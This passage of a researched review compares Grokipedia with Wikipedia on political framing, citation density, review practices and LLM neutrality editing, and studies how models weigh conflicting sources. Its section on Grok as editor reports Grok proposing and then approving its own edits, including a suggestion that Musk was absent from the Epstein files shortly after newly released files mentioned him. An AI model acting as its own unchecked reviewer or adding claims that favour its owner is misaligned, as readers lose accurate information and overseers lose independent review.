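Yasseri and Mohammadi also found fewer references per word on Grokipedia. Its reference lists are longer, but its articles have grown even more, so a reader checking a given sentence is less likely to find a source for it.

### Framing on controversial subjects

Eibl and colleagues compared the two encyclopedias on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A program trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most pages in both encyclopedias averaged on the left side of the scale. Grokipedia scored further right on all six subjects, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Only its articles on cannabis and gun control averaged on the right side, at around 0.6.

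Grokipedia also placed right-leaning sentences nearer the top of the page, where more people read them. The two encyclopedias' articles became less alike from the opening sections onward, and they differed more on these six subjects than on 100 random ones.

The study covers only twelve articles, and its program is better at comparing texts than at finding the political center. For example, it classified a Grokipedia sentence as left-leaning when the sentence reported that the Sandy Hook school shooting had killed 20 children and six adults and renewed calls for federal action. The sentence is accurate and belongs in an encyclopedia. The finding that Grokipedia is further right than Wikipedia is therefore more convincing than the finding that both lean left.

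In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to compare the introductions of 395 pairs of articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. According to Vlahos and colleagues' summary, the framing was similar except on American politics, where Grokipedia was more flattering and put less emphasis on conflict. A program that only scores text on a left-right political scale would miss flattery, which is a different fault from partisanship.

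### An audit by four language models

Vlahos and colleagues (July 2026) conducted the largest study of political framing. They began with a list of people who served in government around the world between 2016 and 2023 and kept the 1,394 with usable articles in both encyclopedias. They described each politician's views using experts' ratings of the politician's party on nine scales, such as economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality.

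Four language models then rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favor), with 0 for neutral. The instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own rule does, which might have favored Wikipedia. To check, the researchers repeated the test on 100 pairs without the definition, and the models gave the same rating 86 percent of the time.

Averaged over the four models, 39 percent of ratings called a Grokipedia article biased, compared with 29.7 percent for Wikipedia. The models differed enormously in how strict they were:

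| Model | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% |

All four models gave the same rating to only 24 percent of articles. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.403. DeepSeek rated 16 percent of Grokipedia articles as biased and Claude rated 85 percent as biased, so the average of 39 percent means little by itself. Without Claude, the averages would be about 24 percent for Grokipedia and 18 percent for Wikipedia.

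The direction of the difference is better supported, because every model, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. Grok's ratings showed the smallest gap. The models' ratings of the same article seldom differed by more than one point.

To see whose politicians benefited, the researchers subtracted each Grokipedia rating from the matching Wikipedia rating and fitted an equation:

ΔY = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₉x₉ + ε

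Here ΔY is the difference between the ratings, each x is the party's position on one of the nine scales, measured in standard deviations from the average, and ε is the part of ΔY that the other terms don't explain. A negative ΔY means that Grokipedia was more favorable to the politician. The constant α was −0.165, so Grokipedia was slightly more favorable to a politician whose party was average on all nine scales.

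The coefficient for economically right-wing views was −0.226. For a politician one standard deviation to the right and average otherwise, the predicted difference is −0.165 − 0.226, or about −0.39, meaning that Grokipedia's article would be about 0.39 points more favorable on a scale from −2 to +2. For a politician equally far to the left, the predicted difference is +0.06, so the two encyclopedias' articles would be almost equally favorable.

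The nine scales together explained 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 percent in Wikipedia's. Wikipedia had its own slant toward politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration, but a politician's ideology predicted the tone of the article much less well than it did in Grokipedia.

No people rated the articles, so the study doesn't show whether human readers would agree with the models. The models may also share a bias. Most large models lean somewhat left in published tests, and models trained partly on Wikipedia may rate its phrasing as neutral because it resembles their training data. Both possibilities could be tested by having politically mixed readers rate a few hundred articles without knowing which encyclopedia they came from.

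### What Grokipedia does well

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some basis. Besides measuring a slant themselves, Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research that found a mild to moderate effect in which Wikipedia tends to associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-center ones. It is reasonable to want a second account written outside Wikipedia's community.

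Grokipedia also decides on suggestions quickly. The median decision took about three minutes in its first months, according to data from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, while a request for comment on Wikipedia usually takes weeks. The number of articles grew about sevenfold in less than a year, and DiResta and Robertson, who criticize how xAI runs the site, say that many of the articles are thorough and well organized.

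Adair, who founded PolitiFact and now teaches journalism, checked what both encyclopedias said about him. Wikipedia's article has about 700 words and no errors, but it dwells on trivial events, underplays important ones and includes no criticism of his work. Grokipedia's has 5,600 words and more context. Adair thinks Wikipedia could learn from Grok's ability to find details on obscure websites and to add balance where an article needs it.

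Adair also counted 32 errors, or about one for every 175 words. Only seven looked like pure inventions. A separate Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002, and credited the coach with Adair's Pulitzer Prize. Both articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

This is a sample of one person, though Adair knows the subject better than any researcher could. Sanger reviewed the first version and traced several inaccuracies to bad sources. He concluded that Grokipedia lacked the judgment to doubt a source, particularly when another contradicted it. Assessing a contested claim depends mostly on that judgment.

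A better use of the same ability would be for a model to suggest missing facts and sources for people to check. Wikipedia's editors could then find the omitted criticism of Adair without also adding the baseball career.

### Grok as editor and reviewer

Grok also proposes changes to its own articles. According to the Tow Center's analysis in CJR, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), its suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and then made up more than three-quarters of all suggested changes. Many seemed to draw on trending topics or the day's news on X, Musk's social network.

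Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. In one case it proposed adding that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused an interview with a Fox News host. It then rejected the addition as a minor personal conflict, as many Wikipedia editors would have done.

The model rejects a third of the suggestions, but its review still isn't independent, because the same mistaken belief can lead it both to make a suggestion and to approve it. When one person reviews another's suggestion, the reviewer at least sometimes knows something the other doesn't. On January 31, 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that Musk had never appeared in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A new batch of the files, released the day before, mentioned him several times.

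DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people made 42.6 percent of all human suggestions in their sample, nearly 40,000 in total. The most active person submitted more than 8,000 corrections on about 4,000 pages.

### The halt and the altered log

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggestions had been pending for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a simple fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public for the first time on June 12. That suggestion also stalled, as did identical ones from other users.

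They then collected 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decisions after April 24. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions that day and none since. In total, 13,002 suggestions were still pending, and people were adding about 216 more each week, apparently unaware that reviews had stopped.

The halt looks more like a shutdown than a breakdown, because the automated accounts that proposed changes had already stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before the review of human suggestions ended. Spam does not explain the halt either. Under the site's own labels, 97 percent of submissions were factual updates, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those.

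The articles also seem to have stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 and found no change in the main text.

They also found that past entries in the log had changed. Each suggestion is tied to the exact words a user highlighted. On March 14, Grokipedia appears to have rewritten articles across the site, and the log could no longer match many of those words. It then relabelled past approvals as rejections, with the message "Highlighted section not found". For the article about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved suggestions now showed as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the article.

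This was probably a software fault rather than an attempt to hide anything. Either way, an outside auditor who counted approvals in July would have concluded that the reviewer was much stricter than it had been. DiResta and Robertson caught the problem only because the Tow Center had saved an earlier copy. The Tow Center had made that copy from xAI's public feed of edits, which had stopped working by early March.

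Updates resumed in late September 2026 after a five-month pause. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report from September 30, says that Grok had begun checking some articles and processing suggestions again. Adair confirmed the restart in November but still found articles that were often out of date.

### What a suggestion form leaves out

Suppose Grokipedia's article says that the Velm Dam destroyed the river's salmon. Ben suggests an edit, citing the fisheries agency's report, and three minutes later Grok rejects it with a sentence saying the evidence is weak. The log shows the rejection, but Ben has nobody to argue with and no other reviewer to ask. He can rephrase the suggestion and send it to the same model.

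On Wikipedia he could add the agency's view himself, and if Ana removed it, he could take the dispute to uninvolved editors. This gives him a practical right of reply, because people other than the original author can affect what the article says.

Wikipedia's public edit history keeps every earlier version of the article, so Ben can show that the agency's view was there in March and that one account removed it in April. Grokipedia's log lists only requests and decisions, and DiResta and Robertson had to use copies from the Internet Archive to find out whether articles had changed.

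The difference matters more when the owner has an interest in the subject. xAI has the final say over everything in Grokipedia, including the article on Musk. McGrady told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Outsiders can't tell how far Musk influences particular articles, because xAI does not publish the instructions or the review process.

The rights Wikipedia gives people are often weaker in practice than on paper, as the stale requests for comment and the slow response to the Croatian complaints show. Adair can see what is wrong with his Wikipedia article but has left it alone because of the site's conflict-of-interest policy. A form that gets a quick answer may be more useful than a discussion page to someone like him, who knows the facts but not the procedures.

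The form would be a good way to begin an appeal, but Grokipedia lacks both a second stage, with a reviewer other than Grok, and a log that xAI can't alter. xAI could add them without giving up automated writing. Paying people to hear every appeal on six million articles would be expensive, but xAI could start with articles about living people and subjects on which reliable sources conflict.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

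Mistakes on Grokipedia reach people who never visit it, through chatbots that cite it. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported tests in which ChatGPT used the site as a source, which Vlahos and colleagues cite as evidence of Grokipedia's indirect reach. Hart's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* reports that citations had also begun to appear in Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews, in Perplexity and in Microsoft's products. AI answers still cite Wikipedia about 70 times as often.

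It is hard to establish how many people read Grokipedia directly. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that the site had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, while the site's own counter recorded more than 83 million views of the article on Barack Obama since launch. At June's rate, the whole site would have had about 60 million visits from launch to August. Either traffic was much higher in the early months or the counter includes many automated visits, some of which could come from AI systems.

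A chatbot can cite a page that did not change its answer. To test whether Grokipedia affects the answers, a researcher could ask the same questions twice, once with Grokipedia blocked from the search results, and compare the replies. The questions should cover subjects on which Grokipedia and Wikipedia differ, because on many others their text is nearly the same.

That similarity can mislead a system that checks whether sources agree, because it may count the two encyclopedias as independent even where Grok copied from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia has since corrected the copied passage, the old error remains on Grokipedia. Articles also went out of date during the halt, so a chatbot that relied on Grokipedia's SpaceX article in July would have missed the share sale. A developer who includes Grokipedia in a retrieval index should therefore record which articles derive from Wikipedia and when Grok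 last changed each one.

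## Language models applying Wikipedia's neutrality rule

On Grokipedia, Grok does every part of an editor's job. Someone who trusts models less might use one only to find and rewrite slanted sentences. This looks like an easy task for a model because Wikipedia's neutrality policy is public and written in plain language, and the site's edit history has many thousands of examples of editors applying it.

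### Early tests on biased sentences

In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium apply Wikipedia's neutrality rule. The study was first released in 2024 and newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the differences it found between models and editors are still useful.

The experiments used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from 2004 to 2019, each showing a sentence before and after an editor removed a slant. In the first experiment, a model saw one sentence at a time and labeled it biased or neutral. Half were biased, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The models averaged 58 percent, and the best combination of model and instructions scored about 64 percent. Giving a model Wikipedia's policy text or ten earlier decisions by editors made no significant difference. The task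 is also hard for people. In an earlier study, crowdworkers found the biased word in a sentence only 37 percent of the time.

The models differed in how readily they called a sentence biased. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83 percent of the sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium more often mistook biased sentences for neutral ones. The models that rated Grokipedia's articles in 2026 also varied widely in strictness.

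Emotive words often misled the models. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 labeled the sentence biased because "hypocrite" is an opinion, although the sentence attributed that opinion to the advertisement, as Wikipedia's rule requires. A developer who filtered training data with such a model would lose many sentences that report accusations and who made them.

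In the second experiment, GPT-4 rewrote 200 biased sentences under four sets of instructions. The researchers compared the words it removed with those the editor had removed, using two measures:

- **Recall** is the share of the editor's deletions that the model also made.
- **Precision** is the share of the model's deletions that the editor also made.

Suppose an editor deletes "unfortunately" and "notorious" from a sentence about the Velm Dam, and a model deletes those two words and three others. The model's recall is 100 percent and its precision is 40 percent.

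GPT-4 averaged 79 percent recall and 37 percent precision. It changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with about four for editors. Editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped, but precision never rose above 47 percent.

Some of the extra changes made the text worse. An editor had cut "noted" from a description of the photographer Mathew Brady. One GPT-4 version also cut it, but added that Brady was "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". Other changes were better than the editor's. Where an article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the editor wrote "treats", which is a stronger claim. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another. Because GPT-4 was scored against one editor's choices, the scores somewhat understate the quality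 of its work.

### Why readers liked edits that editors might reject

Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed pairs of rewrites to 147 American crowdworkers without saying which came from a model. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral about 70 percent of the time and more fluent 61 percent of the time.

These readers saw a finished sentence without the article or its sources. GPT-4 had usually fixed the grammar as well as the slant, which probably made its version look more professional. An editor has to check that the sources support each new word, so a rewrite with 14 changes takes much more work to review than one with four. A volunteer may also resent having a whole sentence rewritten to remove one adverb. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, suggests that editors sometimes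 keep their changes small to stay on good terms with colleagues.

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters judge neutrality as these crowdworkers did, training will probably reward heavy rewriting, including additions that nobody has checked against a source.

### Giving newer models the rule that applies

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is about 15,000 words long, and only a few passages apply to any one sentence. Retrieval systems usually look for passages that resemble the user's text. For a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization", such a system finds advice on describing political movements. It misses the relevant rule, which covers stating disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice, because that rule doesn't mention politics.

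In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) had a model split Wikipedia's neutrality policy into 119 rules, each with a condition and an action. For example, if a sentence gives an opinion in Wikipedia's voice, the editor should use a neutral term or attribute the opinion to a source. For each new sentence, a model checks every rule's condition separately. This check leaves out the actions, because an appealing action might lead the model to pick a rule that doesn't apply. The model that rewrites the sentence then receives only the actions of the matching rules.

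A language model rewrote 107 sentences that editors had reported on Wikipedia's neutrality noticeboard between 2020 and 2024. Another model judged whether each rewrite fixed the problem.

| Guidance given to the model | Fixed by DeepSeek-V4 | Fixed by Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Passages that resemble the sentence (best result) | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 62.6% |
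| Only the rules that apply | 68.2% | 64.5% |

The improvement over no guidance may be misleading. The published instructions tell the model to copy the sentence unchanged if none of the supplied rules applies. If Sun and colleagues used the same instructions when they supplied no rules, a model that followed them would have fixed nothing. Qwen's near-perfect scores for preserving the original without rules suggest that it mostly copied the sentences.

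Choosing the applicable rules worked better than finding similar passages, but it beat supplying all the rules by only five sentences for DeepSeek and two for Qwen. Two students who rated 40 of the cases found no significant difference between those two methods. They were also more lenient than the judging model, accepting 92 percent of the rewrites made with only the applicable rules, while the model accepted 70 percent of the same rewrites.

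Policy text hadn't helped in the earlier detection experiment, but here an editor had already found the problem. Models therefore seem more useful for drafting a fix than for deciding whether a sentence needs one. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better at both tasks. More recent test cases may come from Hwang and TeBlunthuis (2026), who are using open models to label when Wikipedia's editors cite or apply the core content policies.

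### Calm wording and due weight

Both studies tested only wording. Sun and colleagues kept only cases where the problem was in a single sentence and told the model not to add sources or viewpoints. This made the rewrites easier to score but left out due weight, the harder part of the rule.

Suppose researchers have published twelve studies of the decline in the Velm's salmon. Eleven attribute it mainly to the dam and one attributes it to warmer water. An article reads: "Some researchers attribute the decline to the dam, while others attribute it to warmer water."

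The sentence has no loaded words and attributes both views, so it would pass any check on its wording. But readers would think that researchers are evenly divided. A fair version would say that eleven of twelve studies identify the dam as the main cause. The original sentence would be fine if the studies had split six to six, so no model can tell from the sentence alone whether it is fair. Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac had the same false balance when it set deniers' figures beside historians' estimates.

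A model that looks for harsh words might also make the opposite mistake and remove one that reliable sources support, such as "pseudoscientific" in the article on homeopathy.

To judge due weight, a model would have to find the studies, decide which are reliable and check whether several rely on the same fish counts. A model with a search tool could do much of this. A developer could test it by changing the split among invented studies from six–six to eleven–one and checking whether the model's summary changes. A model that writes "researchers disagree" both times isn't applying due weight, even if its tone is calm.

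### Finding contradictions between articles

English Wikipedia is too large for anyone to compare every claim with every other article. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that helps people find contradictions. CLAIRE takes one fact from an article, searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages about the same thing, and looks up background when a name or term is unclear. It then reports possible contradictions with the evidence for each, and a person decides whether they are real.

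Suppose the article on the Velm gives 1990 as the year the dam opened, while a list of dams gives 1991. One date may be wrong, or one may be the year the reservoir began to fill and the other the year the power station started.

Semnani and colleagues estimated from a random sample that at least 3.3 percent of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. This is a minimum because their detection system misses some contradictions. They also found contradictions affecting 7.3 percent of the examples in FEVEROUS and 4.0 percent of those in AmbigQA, two datasets for testing AI systems on facts from Wikipedia. A model can therefore lose a point for an answer that another Wikipedia article supports.

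In a small trial, experienced editors found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies with CLAIRE than without it in the same amount of time. Without human help, the best system had an AUROC of 75.1 percent, meaning that, given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact, it would rank the contradictory one as more suspicious about three times in four. That is useful for deciding what an editor should read first, but too unreliable for automatic corrections.

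Even a perfect detector of conflicts between articles wouldn't show which article to change. Two articles may conflict because one has an error, or because they follow reliable sources that disagree. When the sources disagree, a program that made the articles match would delete a contested claim that both articles should describe.

### Wikipedia's rules on machine-written text

On English Wikipedia, an editor can use a language model to look for contradictions, but not to rewrite someone else's slanted sentence. In August 2025 the community adopted a policy that lets editors nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, and in March 2026 it prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content.

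Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes two exceptions to its ban on AI-generated articles. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of the suggestions after checking them, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use models to translate articles from other language editions under separate rules. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* notes that editors who do this must be sufficiently fluent.

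German Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Ukrainian Wikipedia followed in May, as reported in InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Its editors may still use a model for tasks such as finding reliable sources.

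The guideline's main reason for the ban is that model-written text often breaks Wikipedia's core content policies. Even when a model only polishes a sentence, it can change the meaning so that the cited source no longer supports the claim. Wikipedia's essay on large language models adds that the text may be incompatible with Wikipedia's license, and that editors shouldn't leave the cleanup to other volunteers.

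Citations are a particular problem. Sage Ross told a panel that today's models can get facts right and recommend useful reading but usually can't match each claim to the source that supports it, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Ross is a longtime Wikipedia editor and the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian on the panel, reported that every student text flagged as machine-written had failed the verifiability rule in some way.

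Editors told Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, that models' text often sounds promotional, which breaks the neutrality rule. Ross, by contrast, worries that anyone can now use a chatbot to write in Wikipedia's neutral style. This used to take promoters real effort, so the style was some evidence that a contributor had learned the rules. Chatbots also quickly pick up new Wikipedia edits, which makes even obscure articles worth manipulating.

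The ban also matters to AI developers because one of its aims, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), is to protect a "purely human-written corpus". Models trained on unfiltered machine-written text can get worse over time. But the ban would also exclude an accurate, well-sourced paragraph about the Velm if a model drafted it. That is reasonable while volunteers have no quick way to tell good drafts from bad ones, but the ban will exclude more good drafts as models get better at citing sources.

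### How well people can detect it

To enforce the ban, an editor has to recognize machine-written text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* mentions signs such as bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. People write that way too, so under Wikipedia's guideline, style alone is not enough to justify sanctions against an editor. Other editors should check whether the text follows the content policies and look at the person's recent edits.

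Software has trouble detecting AI-generated text of the kinds that Wikipedia editors actually produce. Developers often test detectors on whole articles that a model wrote from a one-line request. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) instead tested them on text from models that were asked to write paragraphs from supplied information, summarize articles and neutralize biased sentences. Detectors trained for the task were right 78 percent of the time on average, compared with 58 percent for those without such training.

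*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested 12 detectors on text from six models in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. On realistic editing tasks, accuracy was up to 32 percent lower than on generic articles for detectors with no training on examples, and up to 10 percent lower for those trained on the tasks. A neutralized sentence keeps most of the original human words, so a detector has little machine-written text to detect. Detectors trained on the editing tasks also worked on generic articles, but not the other way round.

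A detector with 78 percent accuracy would wrongly flag many human-written articles. Quaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that about 5 percent of new Wikipedia articles may be machine-written. If a detector is right 78 percent of the time on both kinds of text, then out of 1,000 new articles it will flag 39 of the 50 machine-written ones and 209 of the 950 human-written ones, so more than four out of five flags will be wrong.

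Some detectors may do much better. Wiki Education ran a commercial one, Pangram, on years of past student work, and it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Pangram's chief executive was on the same panel, but the result is still good evidence that the detector rarely accuses human writers. The result doesn't show how much machine-written text Pangram misses, and Quaremba and colleagues didn't test it. Wiki Education's instructors treat a flag as a reason to start a conversation. Some flags came from machine-written text already in the articles their students were editing.

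Checking a passage against its sources is slower but often more useful, because it finds unsupported claims whether a person or a model wrote them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define neutrality

OpenAI's neutrality rule for its models is close to Wikipedia's. Under the 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, the models should describe significant views fairly, particularly those with support in reliable sources. They should also make clear how much support each view has and give it attention accordingly, which is similar to Wikipedia's due weight rule.

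Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks it to be fair to people across the political spectrum, use neutral terms and present several perspectives where there is no consensus. The constitution also warns against false balance and asks Claude to state clear evidence plainly, even when some people won't like it.

The companies' published tests measure something narrower. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI described about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded in ways that ranged from neutral to politically charged. A model graded the answers for five faults, such as giving a personal opinion, covering only one side or inflaming the user's views. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. The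 second figure is hard to interpret because most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics. The test excluded web search, so it didn't cover how ChatGPT chooses sources.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests to argue for and against the same policy. A grader model checked whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused to answer. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 did slightly better. Anthropic published the test, so others can rerun it or change the grader.

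Equal treatment is a sensible standard for requests to argue one side, but it isn't the same as due weight. If one user asks Claude to explain why the dam killed the salmon and another asks why it didn't, two equally detailed answers would score well on a test of symmetry, even if eleven of twelve studies blame the dam. Anthropic's warning against false balance applies here, but the test can't show whether Claude follows it.

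The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes that as many people as possible on each side of a debate should agree that an answer fairly includes their view, and that the approval rate should be the same on each side. The article presents this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality rule. It would work well for a dispute about values, such as whether cheap electricity is worth the loss of a fishery. But on a factual question, it departs from due weight. People who believe the Earth is flat might never approve of an accurate answer, and adding material to please them would make the answer worse.

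The companies also apply their rules differently from Wikipedia, where a successful objection changes the article for everyone. Arguing with ChatGPT normally changes only the user's own conversation, and OpenAI decides whether the next version will answer differently.

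## How language models choose between conflicting sources

If someone asks a chatbot with web search what killed the Velm's salmon, the search may return both the 2018 review, which attributes the deaths to the dam, and the fisheries agency's report, which attributes them to warmer water. A knowledge conflict occurs when retrieved documents contradict each other or what the model learned in training. The model may report both views, follow only one, or fall back on its training. A basic system has no separate step to compare the sources before the model answers.

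*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for a quarter of open-ended factual questions, even when the question is clear.

### An experiment with invented facts

When a model sides with one document on a real question, it is hard to tell whether it had already learned the answer in training or whether that passage was better written. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ruled out both explanations by using 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities. They changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to produce 7,440 pairs of equally plausible descriptions. A model was given each pair as two plain tables and had to choose between their answers.

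The researchers also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. They tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

To measure the effect of a source, they compared the model's answer with and without the source names:

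SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

P(A | C) is the probability the model gives to answer A when the tables list no sources, and P(A | C′) is the probability when each table lists one. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1.

Suppose one table gives 1990 as the year the Velm Dam opened and another gives 1991. Without sources, a model assigns "1990" a probability of 0.44 and "1991" a probability of 0.36, with the rest going to other text. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives "1990" a probability of 0.44 ÷ 0.80 = 0.55. The researchers then attribute the 1990 table to a government agency and the 1991 table to a social media user, and the rescaled probability of "1990" rises to 0.80. The score is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points in favor of the agency.

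Subtracting the first number corrects for the fact that the model already gave 1990 a higher probability, which may be only because that table came first. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders to account for this possible order effect. A model's "preference" for a source means only this change in probability.

All 13 models favored a table with a named source over one labeled "No source available". Across the models, government ranked first overall and newspapers second, while named people and social media users tied for last. Eleven models ranked both government and newspapers above both named people and social media users. Every model also favored newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

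The source a model says is more credible does not reliably predict which source it will follow. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one source as more credible but significantly favored the other when answering questions. Most models also chose one of the conflicting answers when "Can't be answered" was an option, although nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct. Seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 4 percent.

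Ranking government sources first is a sensible default for a date of birth, but a poor one when the government is a party to the dispute. In the Velm dispute, it would favor the agency that licensed the dam. The experiment didn't include scientific journals, so it doesn't show where the 2018 review would rank. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend the ranking, and they note that special interests can capture institutions.

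### When a weaker source repeats itself

The researchers then set a government agency against social media users and added either a second copy or a second user on the weaker side. They measured how much each addition changed the score.

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.90 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.04 points |
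| One table that names both users | 6.17 points |

When the social media table appeared twice, every model switched to its answer, even if both copies came from the same user. When a single table named two users, the models kept the government's answer.

A second copy of a claim from the same person influenced the models a lot, while agreement from a second person influenced them very little. A careful reader would do almost the opposite, because the second copy adds no evidence and the second person's agreement adds some, provided neither person copied the other.

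Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained one model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to minimize this quantity:

L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repeat ‖ student without repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repeat ‖ student with repeat)

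D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary pairs. The second term has four times the weight and penalizes the student if repeating a table moves its answer away from the one the teacher gave without the repeat.

The training examples used newspapers and named people, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When the prompt also asked the model to consider credibility, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55 where a government source conflicted with unsourced information. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. Against social media users, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

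This shows that training can remove most of the bias in one small model on a simple task. The student also learns the teacher's ranking of sources, including any mistakes in it. The test allowed no step-by-step reasoning, which many current chatbots use before answering. A leading model that reasons this way might notice that two passages are identical, but the experiment did not test this.

### Real documents that disagree

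*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 920 cases, each with a yes-or-no health question, two real documents that contradict each other, and an answer based on scientific evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 94.5 percent of the time when the correct document came first and 81.1 percent when it came second. A developer who changes how search results are sorted could therefore change the answers without changing the evidence. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the other models in the study had only 1 to 8 billion weights.

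A document can also conflict with the model's training. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, first asked seven models to judge claims from memory. They then showed accurate evidence to models that had been wrong and false evidence to models that had been right. Their main measure is:

Margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

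The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that a model fixes when given accurate evidence, and the persistence rate is the share of right answers that it keeps when given false evidence. The margin is the correction rate minus the share of right answers that the model gives up, so a model that fixes 60 percent and keeps 70 percent has a margin of 0.3. A negative margin means that false evidence misleads the model at a higher rate than accurate evidence corrects it.

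Only two of the seven models, DeepSeek-v3 (+0.235) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.085), had positive margins. GPT-4o-mini scored −0.521 and Llama3-8B scored −0.661. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, so current leading models may well do better than all seven.

These two studies used claims with known answers. For a contested claim, a good answer has to say that the sources disagree. Hou and colleagues tested whether models do this in 2024 with WikiContradict, a set of questions based on real contradictions in Wikipedia. According to Liu and colleagues, the leading models of the time often ignored the conflict and gave overconfident answers.

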